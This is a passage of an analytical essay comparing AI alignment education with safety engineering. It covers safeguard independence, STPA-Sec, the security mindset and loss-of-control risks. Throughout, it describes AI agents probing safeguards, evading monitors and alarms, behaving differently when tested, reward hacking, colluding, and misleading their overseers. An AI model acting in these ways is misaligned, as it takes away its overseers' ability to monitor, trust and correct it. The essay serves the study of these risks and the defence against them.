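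Many alignment researchers accept the basic point. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda, takes its definition of safety from Leveson and acknowledges that alignment does not directly address a system's effects where people use it. It adds that a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

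Defenders of courses on aligning agents reply that a general-purpose model carries its dispositions into every deployment. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that companies will use future systems in varied and sometimes high-stakes settings that nobody can anticipate, so researchers need better ways to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

The scale of deployment strengthens this reply. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes data once in every 10,000 tasks, and 1,000 companies each give it 1,000 tasks a day. That makes about 100 wrongful deletions a day. A company with perfect safeguards prevents only its own, about one every ten days. If the developer halves the agent's error rate, there are 50 fewer deletions a day, including at companies with no safeguards. A cloud provider that delays all deletions could also protect many companies at once. The advantage therefore comes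 from improving something that many deployments share, and the model is the most widely shared part.

Governance researchers have a similar dispute. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies*, supporters of controls on models argue that preventing some harms is most efficient during development. Critics reply that such controls hold back useful applications and do little to prevent harm.

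Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, provide evidence for both sides. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users and whoever supervises them. For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The second hospital's system is more careful, and no test of *M* alone could reveal the difference.

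The researchers then examined 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. In a separate experiment, coders rated 180 transcripts from three leading models without knowing which scaffolding each transcript used. An instruction to help users check the answer raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another, so the result depended on both the instruction and the model. Because the experiment varied instructions but not budgets or managers, it supports Dobbe on scaffolding more directly than on organizations.

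Measuring dispositions also has limits. Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently expressive AI system will meet an alignment requirement for every possible input, and that a finite set of tests cannot generally settle the question either. These are worst-case results, so tests of narrower properties can still be useful. He also cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests on such tests. This suggests that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so laboratory measurements may not show how it will behave for customers.

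Students therefore need both kinds of analysis. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model pursues a goal from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which it acts, and proposes safeguards for each. Dobbe's criticism applies to an alignment course if it lets students conclude that a product is safe because its model did well on tests.

### Would a company use the safeguards?

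Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher who works on alignment, argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that AI safety is not purely a technical problem because of the incentives involved. He says safety is expensive and is a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it.

Krueger's main example of an expensive safety measure is human oversight. An AI system might produce a result in milliseconds, but its developers now spend weeks discussing such a result before they decide what to do next. A company that removes people from the process saves those weeks, and a careful competitor falls behind. He dislikes the term "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system, because it implies a one-time expense. Much of the cost comes from finding out whether the system is safe, and that work continues.

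To explain the common good, Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. To the owner, this looks like a small personal risk for a fortune, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among the world's roughly eight billion people. Because the owner receives the profit while almost all of the risk falls on other people, the owner will spend too little on reducing it. If many companies can build such systems, Krueger expects one of them to cause the catastrophe soon.

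Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger" between a badly aligned system and a trustworthy one. Nobody wants to deploy a system that does not do what they ask, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it grows. Suppose an agent fails badly in 40 percent of tasks, so companies try it on only 100 tasks and see 40 bad failures. An improved agent fails badly once in 1,000 tasks, so companies give it ten million tasks and see 10,000 bad failures, although its failure rate is 400 times lower. Whether real systems follow this path depends on whether use grows faster than reliability, and Krueger gave no measurements of either.

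Even perfect alignment would not settle who holds power. Krueger imagines everyone waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would start to exploit weaknesses in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. AI systems that obey their users might have a similar effect, though society could perhaps adapt if the change were gradual. If the systems obey their developers instead, a few people would hold extreme power.

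The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* extends the argument to research. It argues that selling products complicates a company's alignment work and raises doubts about whether its methods are suited to preventing catastrophes. *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies might not implement a solution to the alignment problem properly, because those that slow down for safety risk falling behind less careful rivals.

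Alignment teachers can answer that even better institutions need technical methods they can require. After Bhopal, a regulator could order a chemical plant to keep MIC cold because chemists knew that cold slows the reaction. A regulator who orders an AI company to make sure its model hasn't learned the wrong goal needs a test for wrong goals, and no dependable one exists. Technical progress can also change the incentives. A company that can supervise an agent for a dollar a day has less reason to skip supervision than one that has to pay a team of experts.

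Krueger himself raises an exception to this answer. He thinks that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time, and a government can ban a dangerous system without knowing how to align it, though it does need other governments to cooperate. Many people consider such cooperation hopeless, and Krueger observes that decades of scientific agreement on climate change have not produced enough action. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions that pessimism about AI, noting that some of the people who seem to be giving in to the race themselves warn that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

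Without a ban, neither kind of work replaces the other. Krueger wants technical researchers to do more to support governance. Krueger also says that almost nobody in AI safety understands the researchers who study fairness and accountability, even though those researchers have relevant expertise. For courses, this implies a modest change. A student who learns how a trusted model can monitor a stronger one should also ask who pays for the monitor, who loses money when it raises an alarm, and whether that person can switch it off.

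### Whose values, and in what setting?

In *The problem with the word alignment*, Grietzer (2024) argues that people use one phrase, "the alignment problem", for at least six:

1. Preventing AI agents from taking over
2. Making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people
3. Getting AI to solve problems as its users or designers specify them
4. Making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves
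5. Teaching advanced agents a human utility function, a complete ranking of outcomes by how much people want them
6. Making sure that AI has good effects on society in the long run

Grietzer wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that studies how markets, governments and other institutions shape AI. He objects that people who speak of a single alignment problem usually assume, without saying so, that solving one of the six would solve the others.

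Grietzer mainly criticizes what he calls the Berkeley Model, after work at a University of California research centre in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI system either has a human utility function or wants to take over. Teaching it human values would therefore be practically necessary to prevent a takeover and practically sufficient for a good future. Grietzer objects to three assumptions behind the model.

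One assumption is that researchers can work out how to give an AI system values and leave the choice of those values to others. But a given method may make some values much easier to teach than others, so the choice of method could favour some values. Another assumption is that learning human values is the main obstacle. People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want, so complete knowledge isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because a system could understand human values and not care about them. The last assumption is that researchers can ignore social and economic surroundings. The institute's founder, Peter Eckersley, worried that markets would favour powerful AI systems that maximize profit at the public's expense.

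Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how fair this is. One suspected that Grietzer had described a weaker version of the Berkeley Model than its supporters held. Another defended the broad label by comparing it with "ethics", which is a useful name for a field even though it covers many different questions. A third suggested keeping the word and being more specific about each problem.

The Berkeley Model also poorly describes what alignment courses now teach. Grietzer acknowledged in 2024 that it no longer dominated technical research. One reason is how developers now build AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that language models learn a good deal about human values from vast amounts of human writing, which has eased the old worry about how to teach a machine such values. Students at MIT now study deceptive alignment and how to control models that may be hostile. Both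 topics start from Grietzer's point that a model can learn what people want and still pursue something else.

His question about the choice of values is harder to answer. Großmann gives the example of researchers who wanted to remove bias from a language system. They broke its association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. Someone had to decide that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning, and they could not have calculated the answer. The same problem appears on a larger scale in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey that identified 32 papers treating alignment as a set of safety constraints. These papers often took their standards of safety from existing datasets, and nobody had systematically checked whether those standards suited other groups of people.

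The political version of this charge comes from "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 article in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted more research on the social systems that AI is part of. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes their argument that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and money, harming rights, justice and democracy.

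Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated work on extinction risk, told Albergotti that it is usually wiser to give different problems different names, since preventing human extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects. This is a reasonable argument for separate courses, but it does not answer Lazar and Nelson's challenge, because someone still has to choose the goals of a system that could cause extinction. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

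Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar also helped to organize, held at Stanford in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and ethics. Another account of the meeting, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, notes that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know things that researchers do not. The Edinburgh Futures Institute cites car design as a warning, because engineers with deep but narrow expertise made wrong assumptions about male and female bodies and built cars in which women died at much higher rates than men.

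Alignment researchers have proposed ways to handle disagreement about values. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process, rather than search for one correct set of values. He thinks this is more plausible than assuming that such a set exists, but points out that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The two groups also disagree less than their arguments suggest. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including Krueger, found significant overlap in what the two groups want from AI.

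### Teaching students where to draw the boundary

Among these critics, Andrus and colleagues wrote most directly about teaching. They focused on graduate students because most computing ethics courses are for undergraduates, and because graduate students go on to lead research, teach and manage companies. They wanted students to learn to draw a "bounding box", the line between what an engineer's model of a situation includes and what it leaves out, and to explain that choice to the people it affects.

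Five mistakes, which they took from earlier research on fairness, show how this goes wrong. They suggest that students guard against them by asking these questions in order:

1. Is a technical solution worth designing at all?
2. Can we predict well enough how the technology will change the people and institutions around it?
3. Can mathematics capture the properties we want?
4. Do our tools suit this setting, or did we design them for another?
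5. Does our picture of the system include everyone who matters?

For example, a designer might use the same definition of fairness for bank loans and for decisions about who stays in jail before trial, although the two settings differ in important ways. Asking the fourth question should help the designer catch this mistake.

Alignment courses already cover some of this under other names. The question about mathematics is close to the problem of proxies, and goal misgeneralization is one way something that worked in one setting fails in another. But the core argument of these courses begins with developers who are already training an agent, so it leaves out the question of whether to build the system at all.

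Andrus and colleagues doubted that more classroom teaching would be enough. They proposed clinics like those in medical and law schools, where students work with real clients over a long period under a professor's supervision. A student might spend months with a hospital that wants to use an AI system, and learn from its nurses what the specification left out. This is a plausible way to teach judgment, but the paper only sketches it and leaves the details to later work.

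### What do the governance sessions teach?

Teachers can also reply that current alignment courses do cover institutions, though usually in one session or in readings for another topic. Whether this answers the critics depends on whether students learn only policy facts, such as what a law requires or which computer chips the United States will not export, or also analyze how a particular organization's structure, budget and incentives strengthen or weaken its safeguards. Organizational analysis matters because a worker at Bhopal who knew every safety regulation in India would still have been in danger from the plant's managers.

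MAIA's governance week covers policies that governments impose on companies from outside, such as liability and export restrictions. A teacher could still use liability to teach incentives by asking how a company would behave if it had to pay for the damage its agent causes. BlueDot's session on how an AI company tests its models could teach participants to analyze organizations if they asked who receives a bad result and whether that person can delay a release. A list of topics doesn't show whether a course is taught this way. The critics therefore have good evidence that these courses spend little time on institutions, but much weaker evidence about what students learn in that time.

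Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, examined the materials of six courses on subjects such as fairness, AI literacy and responsible AI. Courses with more technical depth explained harms more clearly but gave less attention to communication and governance. Courses that concentrated on social criticism often didn't explain the technical causes of the harms they discussed. Skills such as working with other disciplines appeared in all kinds of courses, but teachers rarely assessed them explicitly. The courses that best connected technology, harm and skills used cases or projects. None of the six was an alignment course and the study is at an early stage, so it shows what to look for in alignment courses, but not what their students lack.

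### How to find out whether graduates lack a skill

A syllabus is a record of what a teacher planned. To show that graduates lack a skill, someone would have to test them.

One possible test gives students documents about an invented company that is about to deploy a coding agent. The documents contain ten faults, of which five concern the agent, such as high scores on tests whose answers it could have memorized, and five concern the organization, such as a release manager whose bonus depends on meeting the date, or an alarm that goes to someone who has left the company. Students write down what could go wrong and what they would change, and examiners who don't know which course each student took count the faults each one found. All the students then try again, half of them with a hint to look at the organization.

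Comparing alignment students with safety engineering students could mislead, because people who choose an alignment course may already think differently from people who choose safety engineering. If a course has more suitable applicants than places, its organizers could assign the places by lottery and, at the end, test both the applicants who got a place and those who didn't. Any difference between the two groups would then probably come from the course.

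| Result for alignment students | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They find few organizational faults, even after the hint | They lack the skill |
| They find few at first but many after the hint | They have the skill but not the habit of using it |
| They find as many as safety-engineering students do | The course has not left them behind on this skill |
| They find no more than applicants who lost the lottery | The course does not teach the skill, though students may have it already |

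The examiners should report the two kinds of fault separately. If safety-engineering students overlook the memorized test answers, that will show a gap in their education too.

None of the critics discussed here ran a test like this, so the charge that alignment graduates cannot analyse organizations is still a reasonable guess from how their courses divide the time. Field boundaries make it more plausible, since they influence what researchers read and whom others treat as an expert, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*. A written test would also not show whether graduates speak up at work. A graduate may notice that the release manager has a bad incentive and say nothing because the release manager is her boss. Supervisors in a clinic of the kind Andrus and colleagues proposed could see what she does.

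## Does safety engineering prepare students for AI systems that search for weaknesses?

Alignment researchers object that many safety engineering methods estimate how often faults occur by chance, whereas a capable agent may search for the rare case in which its safeguards fail. Such a search is adversarial optimization, whether a person or an AI system does it.

For decades, computer security has dealt with opponents that search for weaknesses. In his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains that a reliable program has to keep working despite random errors, while a secure one has to keep working even when an intelligent opponent tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. He calls the first case "Murphy's computer" and borrows the name "Satan's computer" for the second.

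Some AI agents already behave a little like that opponent, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them.

### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of asking how an intelligent opponent could make a design fail. Yudkowsky explains it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the dialogue, a security professional imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, and a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still be able to work one out. Random testing would therefore show a failure rate of zero, which is accurate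 for random inputs but doesn't measure the risk from that person.

Yudkowsky adds that the search itself matters more than whether an opponent is behind it. Any process that strongly favours particular outcomes can push a program into states its designers never imagined, much as heavily optimizing a proxy exposes its errors.

He separates the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the computer can still decrypt the passwords, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password, so she no longer has to assume that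 nobody can read the file.

Hiding seven keys in seven places would help less than it seems to, because an attacker who has found two has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly and can use it to get the other five.

Safety engineers will find some of this familiar, because system safety also prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it. Yudkowsky similarly advises that an AI system that discovers a new ability should wait for its operator to approve it, because an operator who has to notice the problem and press a stop button may be too slow. At PocketOS, anyone would have been too slow.

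In the MIRI dialogue, the security professional says that adversarial reasoning is easier to teach than the deeper habit, though many people master neither. Yudkowsky has described an exercise in which MIRI asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful on a computer of unlimited power or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. One reader of the dialogue suspected that adversarial reasoning and the deeper habit lie on a continuum. If so, practice at imagining attacks should also develop the deeper habit.

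### Three safeguards and a thousand attempts

Suppose a company has three safeguards against harmful commands from an agent, and each one misses 1 percent of them. If the safeguards fail independently, all three miss the same command one time in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have one shared cause. For example, all three safeguards might use the same language model, which misreads certain unusual commands. The shared cause defeats every safeguard at once for 0.1 percent of harmful commands. The remaining misses, 0.9 percent for each safeguard, are still independent:

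0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The joint failure rate is now about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than before. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it, but making the shared cause half as likely would halve it.

Safety engineers already look for common-cause failures, and some computer science students learn about them too. In course slides at Columbia University, Steven Bellovin (2016) warns that separate teams writing the same program do not produce independent bugs. The specification they share may be wrong, or they may misunderstand it in the same way.

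The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of getting past all the safeguards, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | Independent safeguards (*p* = 0.000001) | Safeguards with a shared cause (*p* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | More than 99.99% |

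An agent that tried one harmful command a minute would make 1,000 attempts in less than 17 hours.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but an agent that learns from failure needs fewer of them. If the safeguards fail to block one of 1,000 kinds of command, an agent that picks at random, with repeats, needs 1,000 attempts on average to find it. An agent that never repeats a failed kind needs about 500. If each refusal also revealed which half of the remaining kinds contained the unblocked one, the agent would need only about ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

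Failed attempts can also help the defender by setting off alarms. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm that gets the agent shut down. The agent succeeds before the shutdown about 1 percent of the time, no matter how many more attempts it would have made. If only 1 percent of attempts set off the alarm, it succeeds about 9 percent of the time. These figures assume that the agent cannot learn to avoid the alarm and that somebody acts on it. At Bhopal, the siren went off so often that people could not tell when it mattered.

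### Does training create an opponent?

Yudkowsky applies the comparison with security to AI in what he calls the AI safety mindset, in which a researcher presumes that every proposal, including her own, is flawed until it has survived determined attempts to break it. He contrasts a security engineer, who needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of, with a bridge designer, who needs to find one design that stands up.

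He doubts that people could build safeguards to contain an AI system far more intelligent than themselves. The first line of defence should therefore be a system that doesn't want to cause harm. As a test, he suggests asking whether the system would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers have built the wrong system, even if it is too weak to do damage now.

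Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replied that computer security is a poor analogy for machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. His main argument was that training has no opponent. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks may soon block almost none. But a training method that gives an AI system acceptable values 99 percent of the time keeps that success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, does not adapt to defeat the method.

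One reader had described security as the engineering of systems that "think back". Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back. He accepted that users attack deployed models, and that a bad enough failure in training would produce an AI system that is a real opponent. He wanted researchers to avoid creating such a system. Yudkowsky has the same aim, but the two disagree about how hard it is to achieve.

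Pope also rejected perfect robustness as a standard. Almost anyone might act badly under torture or starvation, but people try to avoid both. An AI system that also avoids situations that would corrupt its values might be safe enough.

The reader agreed that training has no intent to trick anyone, but pointed out that it still searches for a program that scores well on the examples and rewards developers chose. Some of the programs it could find are able to reason about the developers in return. Developers therefore need the security mindset when they choose the examples and rewards, before there is an opponent.

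Later evidence partly supports each side. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models gamed their tasks more often after reinforcement learning, although the training procedure included no adversary. Pope's 99 percent is also less secure if developers train a model against a detector of bad behaviour, because training then rewards whatever the detector misses. On the other hand, most of the gaming that researchers have measured is a search for a higher score on the task, which falls short of a plan to escape human control.

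*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024), an online essay, explains more exactly where the pressure comes from. Developers rely on assumptions about their data and training methods. No amount of effort can make a true assumption false, so the developers are safe if all of their assumptions are true. But if one is false, a better learner is more likely to discover that, or to learn something that follows from its being false. The developers would then be safer with a system that learned less, and to that extent their interests conflict with its training, whether or not the system wishes anyone harm.

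In one of the essay's examples, Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations responded by eating more of their eggs and larvae, while others developed more slowly or became less fertile. Natural selection is not an opponent, but it still produced cannibalism, which met Wade's criterion in a way few people would have expected. In another example, an AI programmer loses reward for every security flaw its reviewers find. When it writes a flaw they miss, it receives full reward, so training strengthens the habit of writing flaws that reviewers cannot see.

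A reader objected that a false assumption can cause harm even if the system never discovers it, as in a nuclear reactor, and that a system might discover one and do nothing. The writer replied that the relevant assumptions are about learning itself, such as that a model trained to predict text will not learn to plan far ahead. This answers the reactor example but not the case of a system that does nothing. A discovery creates pressure only if the system also gains something by acting on it.

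For any safeguard, students can ask whether the agent would do better at its task by getting past it. Engineers can treat a smoke detector's failures as chance because a fire has no goal that avoiding the detector would serve. But a coding agent may finish its task sooner by avoiding an approval step, so that step's failures need a different analysis.

### Do alignment techniques fail independently?

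Defence in depth has become popular among alignment researchers too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, since no single technique is reliable enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released in 2025, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether the techniques would fail in the same conditions. They point out that ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

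The comparison covered seven techniques. Alignment courses commonly teach four of them: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another model, debate and weak-to-strong generalization. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker models and then trains a stronger model on the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

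For each technique, they considered seven conditions in which it might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| Capability becomes extreme or rises in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
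| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere | All except Scientist AI |

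The table follows Dung and Mai's summary, in which neither early deception nor collusion is a problem for iterated amplification. However, their discussion treats both as possible problems.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization may fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback may fail under five of them. These three techniques also fit most easily into how companies already train models. A company that used all three might have little more than one layer of protection, even if it counted three.

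Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because they share only one condition, dangerous generalization. But nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading model, or that the two techniques are compatible. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared conditions, but they are costly, so they face the incentive problem that Krueger described. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

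Dung and Mai base their analysis on argument and a reading of earlier research, and they call it exploratory. A shared failure condition also doesn't show how closely two techniques' failures are correlated, because both might fail at some high level of capability but one could fail years before the other. The table therefore does not provide the share of common misses that the earlier calculation needs. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety tests and institutional safeguards, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they analysed.

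They advise prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions, even if those techniques are less reliable. For example, a developer might have a safeguard that misses 1 percent of harmful actions and be able to add one of two others. The first candidate also misses 1 percent, but the existing safeguard also misses 90 percent of those actions, so the pair misses 0.9 percent. The second candidate misses 10 percent, independently of the existing safeguard, so the pair misses 0.1 percent. Adding the second candidate therefore leaves one-ninth as many missed actions as adding the first, even though it misses ten times as many by itself.

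### Hazard analysis with an attacker in it

Terrorism analysts had to adapt engineers' methods to deal with intelligent adversaries before AI agents created the same need. The US Department of Homeland Security had used event trees, which follow possible sequences of events and give each branch a probability. Event trees suit equipment failures and storms, but the department had also treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on the damage an attack would do. A National Research Council committee criticized this in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended models in which attackers observe the defences and then choose whatever serves their aims best. It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attacker.

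The change can reverse a decision. Suppose someone can delete a company's bookings through its database, at a loss to the company of $100,000, or through its cloud provider, at a loss of $60,000. In the past, nine in ten deletions went through the database. For the same money, the company can either block the database route completely or partly protect both routes. Partial protection would reduce the loss to $40,000 through the database and $30,000 through the cloud provider.

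| Defence | Average loss if past frequencies continue | Loss if an attacker picks the worst remaining route |
|---|---|---|
| Block the database route | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Partly protect both routes | $39,000 | $40,000 |

An analyst who relies on past frequencies will block the database route. One who expects an attacker to adapt will protect both.

This problem affects STPA less because STPA does not start from frequencies. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson counts both intentional and accidental losses. Her definition of a hazard already assumes worst-case conditions, and an opponent who waits for the right moment is one way those conditions can occur.

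In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Young and Leveson extended STPA to cover attackers and called the result STPA-Sec. Analysts identify losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as before, but they now include deliberate causes when they ask how each unsafe action might happen.

Young and Leveson argue that analysts should concentrate on weaknesses in the system, which they can control, before considering who might attack it. The remedy is often much the same whether the cause is an attack or an accident. In their example, the malicious software Stuxnet damaged centrifuges because the automated controller's process model was wrong, so it commanded centrifuges to speed up when they were already at full speed. A broken sensor could have caused the same command, and a separate speed limit that neither the sensor nor the software could change would have protected against both.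 This approach suits a coding agent, which has legitimate access to the system, as an employee does.

Analysts still have to think of the attacks, and an exercise at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute shows that they can miss many. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the exercise, in which two teams competed over an imaginary base. Drones guarded the base, and one person supervised them through an AI agent. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version of the same method, without full knowledge of the system.

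The teams identified the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. They also identified most of the same hazards, though the defenders missed that a drone might become uncontrollable. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten were at least partly successful.

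Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and helps attackers look beyond the AI model. The exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether defenders using another method would have done worse. Some of the defences still need practical tests. Both teams had used versions of the same method, which probably made the attackers easier to predict than a stranger or an AI system would be. Students who finish an STPA should therefore expect an opponent to find attacks they did not list.

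### When the agent can influence its controllers

Oliver Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, recommends Leveson's control structure in a 2026 essay. He adds that AI complicates it because an agent, unlike the chemicals in a plant, can in principle act on any level above it, including the company that runs it, the regulator and the public. The agent might do this because somebody told it to or because it has the wrong goal.

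Sourbut asks what each controller needs in order to do its job: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Students can turn these into questions about the coding agent at the invented booking company.

| What a controller needs | Question about the agent | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Can it change what the developer sees? | It writes the report on its own work |
| Understanding | Can the developer follow what it did? | It produces more code than anyone reads |
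| Deciding | Can it influence the developer's decision? | Its explanation is persuasive but wrong |
| Acting | Can the developer still stop it? | It has a credential that nobody remembered to cancel |

Two requirements from the earlier STPA are strong when judged by these questions. The log that the agent cannot alter protects sensing, and the backup it cannot reach limits the damage if every controller fails. Approval of individual commands is weaker, because the developer may depend on the agent's own account of what a command will do.

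Sourbut describes loss of control as a process in which a breach at one level makes the next breach easier. If AI systems take over most of a company's research, for instance, fewer employees are left to notice and report a problem. Laws may also change more slowly than the technology they are supposed to control. He expects AI to help with oversight too, for example by giving governments earlier warning of new developments. The essay describes possible failures but does not estimate how likely each one is.

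Sourbut's argument also complicates the calculation for three safeguards. If one agent can make a log misleading and deceive a reviewer and a regulator, it is a common cause of failure, even though an analyst might consider them independent because they use different people and equipment.

### Which methods carry over?

The objection is strong against some parts of safety engineering and weak against others.

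| Method | Verdict for an agent that searches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous access and delaying irreversible actions | Carries over | The protection does not depend on what the agent intends |
| Losses, hazards and safety constraints in STPA | Carries over | None of them needs a failure rate |
| Loss scenarios in STPA | Needs changing | Analysts must add deliberate causes and agents that interfere with feedback |
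| Fault trees | Needs changing | The tree still shows which events combine to cause a loss, but an agent's choices have no stable probability |
| Defence in depth | Needs changing | Analysts must look for shared causes and limit the number of attempts |
| Risk priority numbers | Fails for deliberate acts | A low score for likelihood can hide exactly the case an agent would look for |
| Adding up the nines of separate safeguards | Fails | The sum assumes independence and random faults |

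The methods that carry over still have limits. An access rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Kaya and colleagues' restricted agents used the planted password in about 0.6 percent of trials, which is too often for a company running thousands of tasks a day to ignore.

Methods that fail against an opponent are still useful for accidental failures. Failure rates, for example, are the right tool for disks that wear out and networks that go down. An agent can also cause harm without being an opponent. Nothing in the evidence from PocketOS shows that the agent was looking for a weakness.

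How well a course prepares students depends on which school of safety engineering it follows. A course built on failure rates and redundancy could teach them the wrong habits, because they learn to multiply small failure probabilities. Leveson's approach prepares them better, particularly if they learn STPA-Sec and then let another team attack their design. Neither approach teaches them how training changes an agent's tendency to search for weaknesses or how to test for that tendency, so they also need the experiments that alignment courses teach.

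Safety engineering also helps less as the agent becomes more capable than its overseers. Alignment techniques share this limit, since four of the seven that Dung and Mai examined may fail when capability becomes extreme. Yudkowsky would avoid facing such an opponent. He thinks that if someone asked a security expert for an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, the expert should ask them not to let the world depend on it.

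## How does each framing explain the same incident?

This section applies both framings to three well-documented incidents. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, in 2025 a chatbot began to flatter its users, and in 2026 an agent attacked a real software project during a test. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the car crash independently. The other accounts come from organizations examining their own products or tests, so their admissions of fault are more convincing than their reassurances.

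### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. For its 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the car hit her.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
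|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle |
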